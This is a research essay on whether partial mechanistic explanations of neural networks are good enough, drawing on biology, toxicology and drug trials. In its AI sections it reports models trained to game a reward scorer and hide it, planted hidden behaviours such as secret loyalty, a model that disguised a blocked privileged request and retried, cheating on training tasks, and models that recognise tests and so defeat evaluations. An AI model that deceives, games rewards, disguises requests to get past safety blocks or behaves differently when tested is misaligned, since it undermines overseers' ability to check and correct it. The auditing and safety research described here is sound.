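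One commenter doubted that the goal makes sense. To be certain of even one answer about a network, you have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in it would change the answer, which again requires understanding every detail. If the answer only has to be very likely right, it's unclear how the goal differs from the pragmatic one. Another commenter defended the ambitious goal because simple warning signs become unreliable with use. If developers keep choosing models that don't show a certain sign, they may end up with models that hide it, whereas someone who understood what causes the sign could remove the cause.

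People also disagree about whether full understanding is possible. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* points out that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists still try to understand organisms, which should be harder. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* suggests that a terabyte-sized model may be impossible to compress into something a person can grasp. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying.

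Nanda's team says it would welcome a complicated method, even one that came from ambitious reverse-engineering, if it verifiably did better on an important task. Smith and colleagues would consider returning to sparse autoencoders if someone made significant progress on their main defects. The team also grants that basic science would be more attractive to someone who expects future AI to be very different from today's language models. Gao names no result that would justify giving up, but if the programme failed for a long time to improve on the stricter tests, that would presumably count against it.

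*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes a compromise in which researchers train an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. The assistant has to express what it finds using a short list of concepts that people can inspect. It might then understand the whole model, while people ask it only the questions they care about.

### Looking for planted behaviours

If partial explanations are useful, they should help people find hidden problems in a model. In 2025 Anthropic tested this with a contest. It trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four investigating teams discovered the hidden objective.

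The contest is weaker evidence for interpretability than this result suggests. Nanda's team credits sparse autoencoders with helping to extract the hidden goal, but notes that the investigators' dataset included some obviously suspicious training documents. Some solutions therefore amounted to an elaborate search through the data. Marks, who helped run the contest, has acknowledged that ordinary semantic search also did well.

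Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model that anyone can study. They tried two ways of getting it to reveal its objective without examining its internals, which were having it write the user's next message and having it continue a text about a strangely behaved assistant. These methods had worked in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, respectively, on Anthropic's model, but almost never worked on the new one.

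A sparse autoencoder did better. One of its 20 most active features responded when the model added needless decimal places, film recommendations or the populations of countries, all of which the flawed scoring system was supposed to reward. But in the original model the same feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms. The researchers, who already knew what they were looking for, were unsure whether the feature would have helped someone who didn't.

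*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared many tools in a larger experiment. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in language models, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation, it made ten guesses at the planted behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

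The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them used the model's internals. They used a second AI system to write many varied prompts, such as the beginnings of texts for the model to complete. Without the second system, the same techniques did no better than conversation.

Tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2% to 46.9%. The best tool that didn't use internals reached 86.6% on the same group. On models with the stronger training against confession, the internal tools did slightly worse than conversation alone. Steering models towards honesty did worst, at 22.3% overall, partly because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on those false confessions.

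An internal tool could still supply a useful clue. The agent found one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts when it used conversation, and in 8 of 16 when a sparse autoencoder pointed it to features about regulation and criticism of governments. It succeeded in 15 of 16 with two of the tools that wrote varied prompts.

In another case, the autoencoder found features about the format of programming contests in a model that cheated on programming tests. This was a good clue, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. The experiment therefore measured the agent's skill as well as the quality of the information. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. This makes it harder to judge an explanation by its usefulness, because a better investigator can solve a case with an explanation that was useless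 to a weaker one.

### What developers reported in 2026

When developers release a new model, they publish a system card that describes the model's abilities and the results of safety tests. Anthropic's 2026 cards include evidence from inside the models.

The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that, in very rare cases, earlier versions of the model broke rules and tried to get around restrictions. In one case, a safety system blocked the model from starting a process with special permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then disguised the request and tried again. During such episodes, features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active. Anthropic took this to indicate that the model was aware of its deception even when its written reasoning left this unclear. A later card, for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, similarly reports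 that Anthropic's interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive".

These claims rest on a small part of the computation. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods used on Mythos Preview, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, at one stage of its training. The researchers also estimated which features influenced the model's output, which is better evidence than activity alone.

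"Aware" looks like one of Craver's filler terms here. The features show that something related to concealment was present in the activations, but a model might represent concealment because it is planning to conceal something or because it recognises that its action could look suspicious. Telling these apart would require knowing what the rest of the model does with the information. The label may be enough for someone deciding which episodes to investigate.

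Anthropic has also trained Claude to describe its own activations in words, and reports in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that these descriptions showed Mythos Preview thinking about how to avoid detection while it cheated on a training task. The descriptions also helped researchers discover that certain training data caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English questions in other languages. The second result is more convincing, because researchers can examine the data without relying on the descriptions. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the system writing the descriptions can invent thoughts, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words.

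*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Anthropic's whole pre-release audit. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. The result covers only overt saboteurs, because none of the three had been trained to hide what it was doing.

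### Useful without being an explanation

A falling barometer helps predict a storm but doesn't explain it. Critics can say the same about a linear probe that detects harmful requests almost perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require an explanation to describe real causes inside the model and to make claims that evidence could refute. A probe's fitted weights don't meet these requirements, however well the probe performs.

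Nanda's team largely agrees. It says its approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability, and it classes the steering of Sonnet as using the model's internals for control, not understanding. It adds that a task can test understanding directly. A researcher who thinks a component does a certain job can predict the effect of changing it, then make the change. This is a good reply, but such a prediction tests whether the explanation is true, so the reply brings back the standards that the pragmatic view seemed to make unnecessary.

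A success counts in favour of an explanation only if it would have been unlikely had the explanation been false. Smith and colleagues' linear probe would work just as well if every theory about how the model represents harm were wrong. By contrast, if a feature drives a behaviour, switching it off should change the behaviour as predicted, and a prediction based on a false explanation would probably be wrong.

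The other half of the objection is that researchers already know the answers to their test problems. They planted the behaviours in AuditBench, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training may leave clearer traces than a problem that arises on its own. Nanda's team accepts that its tasks are stand-ins. It says researchers can rarely study their real goal directly, because that goal usually concerns future models. It therefore advises them to keep asking how the stand-in might differ from the real goal.

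Marks is unsure whether exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability is worth much more than the approximate kind, and infers that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, "shitty, vague interpretability should already be useful". Present usefulness is a reasonable criterion for choosing research projects, but an explanation with no present use isn't necessarily a bad one, since the account of the ion channel's structure would have been just as true before anyone found a use for it.

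### The verdict on the 432-parameter network

Someone who holds this view would first ask why anyone wants to explain the network. Some tasks don't require an explanation. A person who only wants the position of the second-largest number should use the hand-built network, or better still a sorting program, which never makes a mistake. Someone who wants to know the trained network's accuracy can run it on 10,000 random sequences, which would also produce about 470 errors to study.

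The account of neurons 2 and 4 allows some predictions. Suppose someone pauses the network halfway through a sequence, sets neuron 2 to 3 and neuron 4 to 0, and lets it continue. The sum of the two should stay close to 3 unless a later number is larger. But running the altered network would show this just as easily. The account also isn't enough to predict which position the network would then choose, because that depends on neurons nobody has described.

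Nanda's team is wary of research on toy networks, whose quirks may not carry over to large models, and wants such projects to have an especially convincing goal and test. ARC has both. It wants to estimate the probability of very rare events, and it tests its methods against sampling. The current explanation fails that test, so it isn't good enough for ARC's purpose, even though the legible part of the network is unusually well understood.

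## What biology, neuroscience and medicine have done with unfinished mechanisms

Biologists and physicians worked with unfinished mechanisms long before anyone trained a neural network. Later research has shown what some of these mechanisms were missing and how much it mattered, as with Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse. Such cases are therefore a good test of how much an explanation can leave out.

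### One rhythm from many circuits

A cluster of about 30 neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, controls the muscles of a lobster's stomach. Some of these neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, a cycle of bursts that repeats about every 1.5 seconds. A pacemaker group fires first and inhibits two other kinds of neuron, LP and PY. When the inhibition ends, the LP neuron rebounds and fires a burst, followed by the PY neurons, and the cycle starts again.

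This explanation includes the parts, what they do and how they connect, but no numbers. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested whether the rhythm depends on each synapse (a connection between neurons) having the right strength, using a simplified model of three neurons and seven synapses. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations of five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, from absent to almost overwhelming.

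They compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 features of the rhythm such as the length of each burst. About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order, and 452,516 (2.2%) were within the lobsters' range on all 15 features. These successful circuits included every combination of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from absent to strongest. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters.

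The other six strengths also matter. For any strength of one synapse, some setting of the rest of the circuit works, but about 98% of all combinations fail. For example, the pacemaker inhibits LP and PY through both fast and slow synapses. If the slow synapse is stronger for LP and the fast one is stronger for PY, PY can recover first and the order reverses. Someone who checked the strengths one at a time could wrongly leave them all out of an explanation. The explanation can omit the exact strength of one synapse, but not how the strengths must relate to one another.

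The result is a bigger problem for the view that reproducing the behaviour is enough. A researcher who had found just one of the 452,516 circuits would have had a model that passed a strict test, but its synaptic strengths would probably have been wrong for any particular lobster. A stricter test would not have helped much. Prinz and colleagues picked a fast, a medium and a slow rhythm and looked for circuits within 10% of each on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 circuits respectively, and the strengths of most synapses still varied over the whole range.

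These circuits respond differently when disturbed. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, built 100 models with similar rhythms and randomly changed the 34 conductances in each. Some models kept their rhythm under changes that stopped the rhythm in others. All of them were more robust to changes in their synapses than to changes in the neurons' own ion channels, so the models share a property that can't be seen in their undisturbed rhythms.

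Real animals behave similarly. Marder (2018) reports in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* that crabs keep up the rhythm through large changes in temperature and acidity, but that extreme changes make it "crash" in ways that reveal differences between individuals. Two proposed circuits can therefore explain the normal rhythm equally well while only one of them explains what happens at high temperatures.

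Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of simulations can show how real circuits are built. The worry is reasonable because the models show only which circuits would work. Marder's measurements partly answer it, since many important properties differ two- to sixfold between animals. But the strengths in the models varied about a hundredfold, so real lobsters and crabs may use only a small part of the range the simulations allow. Prinz and colleagues also point out that a real circuit has to keep working while chemical signals alter it, which could rule out many of their candidate circuits.

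### A wiring diagram with signals missing

*C. elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. In 1986 researchers published a map of its nervous system, reconstructed from electron microscope images. It was the first nearly complete wiring diagram of any animal.

The diagram had some obvious gaps. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* reports that a major one remained among the neurons of the ventral cord, which runs along the worm's belly. Some researchers who later tried to assemble the whole diagram filled this gap by assuming, without justification, that a few reconstructed neurons were typical of others.

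Another, less obvious omission was neuropeptide signalling. Neurons release neuropeptides, small molecules that can reach other neurons without a synapse, so a map of synapses doesn't show where these signals go. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* presents a draft map of this "wireless" network, based on which neurons make each neuropeptide and which have a receptor for it. The network is dense, and several of its hubs are neurons that few people had studied.

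Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured the signals directly by activating neurons in the worm's head with light and recording how the others responded. They collected data on 23,433 pairs of neurons. The responses differed from the predictions of models based on the anatomy. Experiments with mutant worms showed that signals travelling outside the synapses were part of the reason.

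It was sensible to presume that two neurons with no path of synapses between them do not affect each other. Once Randi and colleagues had the measurements, the presumption was easy to correct, as a default should be. Nobody could have corrected it by studying the wiring diagram more carefully, because the diagram looks the same whether such neurons signal each other without synapses or not at all.

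Researchers can still reproduce some of the worm's neural activity without the missing signals. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December 2025, simulates a core group of neurons involved in moving forwards and backwards. It stimulates them one at a time, as Randi and colleagues did with real neurons, so the two sets of responses can be compared. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, published in September 2026, uses a simulation to link groups of neurons to particular behaviours. Its groups differ from those in the measured signals, although the two sets of neurons don't match well enough for a direct comparison. According to the paper, the measurements also include signalling outside the synapses, which the simulation leaves out.

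### A living cell with an incomplete parts list

In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with as few genes as they could manage. They started from a synthetic version of *Mycoplasma mycoides* with 901 genes and removed genes it could grow without. The result, JCVI-syn3.0, has 473 genes and divides about every three hours.

Researchers built a living cell and knew that it needed nearly all of its genes. But according to *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*, nobody could give a specific function for 149 of the genes, or 31%. For 79 of these, nobody could name even a broad category.

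The count has since fallen by about half. Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, put the share of protein-coding genes with unknown functions at about 15%. They compared the sequences and predicted shapes of 56 of the least understood proteins with those of known proteins, and found informative matches for 16. Some probably carry molecules through the cell membrane. Nobody has yet confirmed these functions by experiment.

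Several of the proteins resemble bacterial toxins or other enzymes but have lost the parts that would make them work, and it is odd that a cell with so few genes should need a broken enzyme. Mushegian and colleagues suggest that deleting such a gene may harm the cell by disrupting a neighbouring gene, in which case the protein itself may not matter. Earlier experiments found this effect in two of the genes, but it does not account for all of them. So deleting a gene, biology's version of ablation, may not even show that the cell needs that gene's product.

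A group led by Zaida Luthey-Schulten has simulated a close relative, JCVI-syn3A, which has a few genes added back and grows faster. In 2019, 91 of its 452 protein-coding genes had unclear functions, according to *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell*. The simulation follows the cell's chemical reactions over a whole cell cycle. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*, a 2023 review, reports that the simulation generally agrees with experiments. The simulation also shows how the cell spends its energy, and how imbalances slow the reading of genes and the making of proteins. Annotation or experiment supports 98% of the enzyme reactions in the metabolic map underlying the simulation.

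The same work identified 30 essential genes with unknown functions. The review adds that researchers later annotated all 452 but relied heavily on computer predictions, and Mushegian and colleagues' count suggests that many of the functions are still in doubt.

By Baetu's test, in which researchers simulate the known parts to see whether they are enough to produce the phenomenon, the simulation is a considerable success. Yet the real cell dies or grows badly without some genes whose functions are unknown and therefore missing from the simulation. These results are compatible because they concern different phenomena, and the known parts may be enough to produce the cell's metabolism without being enough to keep the cell alive.

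### A chip that engineers already understood

Nobody fully knows how a worm or a bacterium works, so it is hard to tell how close an analysis has come. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied the methods of neuroscience to a processor that people designed, the MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Its 3,510 transistors form logic gates, the gates form adders and registers, and these carry out one instruction after another. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods would lead to this description.

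"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (Jonas and Kording, 2017) uses a simulation of a microprocessor accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treats the three games as behaviours. Jonas and Kording knew every connection and could record every transistor, so they had better data than any neuroscientist has on a brain.

They first removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of the three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. According to Communications of the ACM, 186 transistors stopped just one game when removed. Those that stopped only Donkey Kong do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that the game happens to need as it starts, though a neuroscientist might call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

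The other methods had mixed results:

| Method | What it found | What the chip's design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one type |
| Compare switching with screen brightness | Some transistors respond strongly to brightness | The five examined have no direct role in setting it |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that look like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products |
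| Test whether one region's activity predicts another's | Several influences between regions | Some are real, one is false, and a real one is missing |
| Summarise all activity with six signals | Signals that match the clock and the switch between reading and writing | These are real, but say little about how the chip computes |

The last method successfully compresses thousands of recordings into six, but it summarizes the chip's activity rather than its computation. An engineer's description is also short, because a word like "register" stands for many transistors, but it explains what those transistors do together.

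Jonas and Kording also looked for relationships among 64 transistors. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but assuming that the transistors were independent gave very poor predictions of how often many of them switched together. Someone who treats the unexplained part of a system as random until they find structure therefore needs to look beyond pairs.

The neuroscientist Michael Lewicki replied in Communications of the ACM that one small group's failure doesn't show that a whole field will fail even with decades to develop specialised tools and theories. But he agreed that more data alone would not solve the problem.

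Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, points out that the study did not stimulate small groups of transistors and record their output. Someone who did this could work out how one transistor behaves, then recognise the logic gates, then the adders. This would probably work for the chip, but Benster acknowledges that nobody knows whether the brain has an equivalent of an adder, or what it would be. Jonas and Kording likewise thought they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had been repeating a single operation instead of starting a game.

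A neuroscientist who blogs as vigji argues in *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* that the chip is a misleading comparison for the brain. Engineers design each layer of a computer to work whatever the other layers are doing, so there is no reason for a transistor to be related to the content of a game. Brains develop gradually, with every part adjusting to the others. Neuroscientists do find single cells that respond to a particular face, and they can change an animal's behaviour by stimulating chosen neurons.

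These replies weaken the inference from chips to brains, but they don't remove the worry that a method can give clear, repeatable results that suggest the wrong account. The same thing can happen in much smaller systems. The Transmitter's *Not playing around* describes a study of an artificial network with a single hidden neuron. Silencing one element at a time gave an inaccurate picture of how the network worked, so the researchers had to silence combinations of elements.

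The simulation of the chip also reproduces the games perfectly, but someone could run it for years without discovering the adder. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), a response to the study, therefore requires a description to preserve how a circuit computes its outputs.

### Judging a chemical by its key events

Regulators have less time than neuroscientists to work out a mechanism, because they have to decide now whether people may be exposed to a chemical. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore asks for less than a full mechanism.

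The EPA's *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005) distinguish a chemical's mode of action from its mechanism of action. A mode of action is a sequence of key events that starts when the chemical interacts with a cell and ends in cancer. A key event is an observable step that is necessary for the outcome, or a biological marker of such a step. A mechanism of action is a more detailed account, often at the molecular level. According to Wiltse and Dellarco (2000), the distinction is practical because the whole process may be very complex, but an assessor has to pick out the measurable critical events.

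Take limonene, which gives oranges their smell. In long-term tests it caused kidney tumours in male rats, but not in female rats or in mice. Toxicologists worked out these key events:

1. A breakdown product of limonene binds to a protein called alpha-2u-globulin, which male rats make in large amounts.
2. The kidney absorbs the protein but can't break it down as quickly as usual, so it builds up.
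3. Kidney cells die.
4. Other cells divide to replace them, and some eventually form tumours.

This is a mechanism sketch because it leaves out the molecular changes that turn a dividing kidney cell into a tumour. But it predicts that rats without the protein should not develop the kidney disease or the tumours. Toxicologists tested this on a strain whose males don't make the protein, and those rats developed neither.

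The World Health Organization's International Programme on Chemical Safety, building on EPA's earlier work, developed a framework for deciding whether such findings apply to people. Assessors first decide whether the evidence establishes a mode of action in animals. If it does, they consider whether basic biological differences rule out any of the key events in humans, and then whether quantitative differences do, such as how fast the body breaks the chemical down. For limonene, they can stop at the second step because people do not make alpha-2u-globulin. EPA decided in 1991 that kidney tumours arising in this way are not evidence of a danger to humans.

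The conclusion covers only those tumours. If limonene caused liver tumours, someone would have to establish a separate mode of action for them, because EPA's guidelines require assessors to assess each type of tumour separately and to consider whether other modes of action are plausible. A mode of action that applies to people may not affect everyone equally, so EPA also asks which "populations or lifestages", as Cogliano's summary puts it, are particularly susceptible.

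If the evidence for a mode of action falls short, EPA generally assumes, to protect health, that tumours in animals are relevant to people and that the risk at low doses is proportional to the dose. Suppose 10% of animals develop tumours because of a daily dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Assessors draw a straight line from this point to zero. A dose a thousand times smaller, 0.05 milligrams, then carries a thousandth of the risk, or 1 in 10,000. (In practice they start from a cautious estimate of the dose, to allow for the limited number of animals.) If the chemical causes cancer only by killing cells, and 0.05 milligrams kills none, the true risk could be close to zero.

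EPA presumes that the unexplained part is dangerous until somebody shows that it isn't, which is nearly the reverse of presuming that unexplained effects are unrelated until somebody finds a connection. EPA's presumption resembles a worst-case bound, but nobody has proved that it is one. EPA says only that its procedures are more likely to overstate a risk than to understate it.

People disagree about how readily to fall back on such default assumptions. In EPA's *Summary Response to Public Comments*, some commenters wanted to keep them because they protect health, while others wanted to avoid them as far as possible. EPA used to start from the assumptions and depart from them if it had good enough reason. Since 2005 it has started from the evidence and used the assumptions only to fill gaps. If the evidence fits both a biological model and the default, the assessor reports both results.

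### Drugs that corrected the wrong step

People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, which begin too early in one of the heart's main chambers. These beats pump blood poorly and can turn into a fatal loss of rhythm. Patients with many of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s physicians had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed that the drugs would save lives.

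*Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages for Safety Pharmacology?* describes the design of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987. Patients who had survived a heart attack received encainide, flecainide, moricizine or a placebo. All three drugs block the channels that let sodium into heart cells. The trial first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra heartbeats, and only then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. It therefore tested the treatment in people for whom the known step in the mechanism, the suppression of extra beats, worked.

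The organisers stopped giving encainide and flecainide in 1989. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). Disturbances of the heart's rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on the placebo. The trial continued with moricizine, but according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, that part also ended early because more patients were dying on the drug.

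A smaller trial had already produced a similar result. In 1980, Cowley and colleagues gave 48 patients a related drug, lorcainide, and 47 a placebo. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that 9 patients on lorcainide died within six weeks, compared with 1 on the placebo. Among the patients whose heartbeats the researchers recorded in the sixth week, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe rhythm disturbances, compared with 13 of 34 on the placebo. Part of this apparent benefit may have arisen because the recordings excluded patients who had died. Cowley and colleagues concluded that lorcainide was effective against arrhythmias, and that their trial was not designed to measure its effect on survival. They did not publish the trial until 1993, too late for it to serve as a warning.

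The explanation behind the drugs was partly right. Extra beats are associated with a higher risk of death, and the drugs did suppress them. But the explanation covered only one of the ways the drugs affect survival. In a heart with scars or a poor blood supply, the same drugs can set off the fatal rhythms they were meant to prevent. Safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease, which was one reason for holding the trial.

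Philosophers disagree about what the case shows. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts that Jeremy Howick uses it to argue that doctors should trust statistical evidence over reasoning about mechanisms. Bennett Holman replies that drug companies' financial interests had distorted the evidence, so the case doesn't fairly compare the two. Both could be partly right. Better evidence about the mechanism might have exposed the danger earlier, but physicians had to count deaths to settle whether the drugs saved lives.

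*Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines extended the trial's warning to other drugs and other forms of heart disease without relevant data. Doctors still prescribe flecainide to people with different rhythm problems and otherwise healthy hearts. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* describes a study that found no significant difference in survival over six years between 236 such patients who took flecainide and 154 patients from a clinic at Duke University. A study of this size could miss a modest increase in deaths, but the drug also has a good record over more than 25 years in carefully selected patients.

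### Covering a gap without filling it

Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and nobody knew how it relieved pain until 1971, when John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, a group of signalling molecules. Psychiatrists have used lithium to treat mania since 1949, and still don't agree on how it works. Lithium is poisonous at doses not far above the useful ones, so doctors measure its level in the blood and watch for damage to the kidneys and thyroid.

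Physicians therefore knew much less about how aspirin worked than about how flecainide did, yet they had better reason to trust aspirin because they had seen what happened to the people who took it. Before the trial, the evidence for the heart drugs mostly concerned the extra beats, the one step everybody already understood. Another thousand recordings of suppressed beats would have made the explanation look stronger without testing whether patients lived longer. A count of deaths was independent evidence, because it would have revealed the harm even if everyone's theory about extra beats had been wrong.

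Toxicologists studying limonene had both a partial mechanism and independent evidence. Rats without the protein showed that the unknown steps do not lead to tumours unless the protein starts them, so toxicologists could leave those steps unknown. Researchers can also disturb the circuit in the stomatogastric ganglion to find out whether something they left out matters.

It also helps to know where the gap is. Users of the minimal cell simulation can look up which genes have no known function and be careful about conclusions that might depend on them. Users of the worm's wiring diagram had a list of unfinished neurons, but no warning about the wireless signals. The physicians of the 1980s could easily have stated their gap, which was that nobody had shown that suppressing extra beats prolongs life. Many prescribed the drugs anyway because the missing step seemed so likely.

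Evidence about outcomes can make up for not knowing a mechanism, but only for the people and harms that researchers have studied. Children had been taking aspirin for most of a century before studies in the early 1980s linked it to Reye's syndrome, an often fatal illness that damages the liver and brain. Doctors had seen the illness, but ordinary experience didn't reveal the link because cases were rare and easy to blame on the viral infection that came before them.

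## Whether safety decisions need a stricter standard than scientific understanding

The main argument that safety decisions need a more complete explanation than science does is that the developer of a powerful AI system may not get a chance to learn from a first disaster. The developer therefore wants to know beforehand that the system won't do certain things. Doctors could still change their advice about aspirin after studies had linked it to Reye's syndrome, because the illness was rare and struck one child at a time.

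### Showing that a mechanism is absent

A presence claim is a claim that a given mechanism exists in a system and does a given job. An absence claim is a claim that a system contains no mechanism of a given kind.

An absence claim, which says that a network lacks some mechanism, depends partly on the remainder, the part of the computation that an explanation does not account for. For example, the five neurons that ARC described in its 432-parameter network can't settle whether the network lacks a special rule for numbers that arrive in descending order, because such a rule might sit in the other 11. ARC also makes a presence claim, that neurons 2 and 4 keep track of the running maximum. Almost no discovery about the rest of the network would overturn it, because the other 14 neurons hardly affect these two.

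The claims people most want in AI safety are claims of absence, such as "this model has no mechanism for deceiving us". These are hard to establish when most of a model is unexamined. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but its chief executive, Amodei, thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more (*The Urgency of Interpretability*, 2025). If so, the features cover about 3% of the concepts or fewer. Finding a single feature that drives deception would show that the mechanism exists, but finding none among the 30 million would not rule it out, because the remaining concepts could still include one.

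The contrast has exceptions. A presence claim can depend on the remainder if some undescribed part cancels the mechanism or takes over its job, as the backup heads do in GPT-2. Researchers can sometimes establish that a mechanism is absent without surveying the whole system, by showing that the system lacks a part the mechanism needs. Toxicologists did this for limonene, which causes tumours in male rats through a protein that people don't make. But they ruled out only that one route to cancer. Nobody has a list of the parts that every deceptive mechanism must have.

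It also matters how one describes the kind of mechanism being searched for. A commenter on Neel Nanda's 2025 post about deceptive AI pointed out that an AI system might enslave people because it had concluded that this was good for them. A search for hostile thoughts in such a system would find none.

### What a million clean tests leave open

Instead of explaining a model, a developer could test its behaviour on a huge scale. Suppose the model fails with probability p each time, independently of the other times. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate that n clean trials leave open is the one that makes this chance 5%:

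(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n (the 3 comes from −ln 0.05 = 2.996). A million trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of three in a million, or about 3,000 failures in a billion uses. To lower the limit to one failure in a billion uses, the developer would need about three billion trials without a failure.

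A million trials are still well worth running. If the model failed once in 10,000 uses, they would produce about 100 failures, so seeing none almost rules out a rate that high. But the trials could miss much rarer failures, and their results may not hold if later use differs from the trials.

Suppose the model misbehaves only when it reads a certain phrase, which occurs in one conversation in ten million. A sample of a million typical conversations has about a 10% chance of including it. If the trigger is an event that hasn't happened yet, the sample may have no chance of including it. People may also start to use a model in new ways. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed, so OpenAI paused access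 and built new evaluations based on what it had learned.

Models can also recognise when they are being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the evaluation company Apollo Research found Claude 4.6 doing this so often that the company did not consider its own tests reliable evidence of alignment. Suppose a model recognises 90% of a million tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 100,000 tests are evidence about ordinary use, so the upper limit on failures rises from 3,000 in a billion uses to 30,000. If the model recognises every test, the tests cannot set a limit.

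Training can make this worse by selecting for faults that the tests miss. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate models have a dangerous fault, and a test detects it in eight of them. If the developer discards those eight, two of the remaining 92 are faulty. If the developer instead retrains the eight until they pass, the retraining might remove the fault from four and hide it from the test in the other four. All 100 models would then pass, but six would be faulty, and running the test again won't detect them. The same could happen with a test of a model's internals if developers trained models to pass it.

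### How sure one has to be

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. He also wonders what probability the Manhattan Project scientists demanded for the claim that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

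Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. In a simple case, one can calculate how much of it to take. Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous mechanism, H the harm from releasing the model if it does, and D the cost of holding the model back if it does not. Releasing the model has an expected cost of pH, and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − p)D. The developer should hold it back if:

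pH > (1 − p)D, which means p > D/(D + H)

Suppose it would cost £10 million to hold back a harmless model and £10 billion to release a dangerous one. The developer should then release the model only if the probability that the mechanism is present is below 10/10,010, or about 0.1%. If releasing a dangerous model would cost only £10 million, the threshold would be 50%.

In practice the developer has more options, such as a release to a few closely monitored users, and nobody knows how much harm a catastrophe would do. But the formula shows why a level of confidence that would satisfy a curious scientist may be far too low for a release.

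Some critics of Rudner argue that scientists should only report probabilities and let others weigh the consequences. Rudner answers that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was flawed, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

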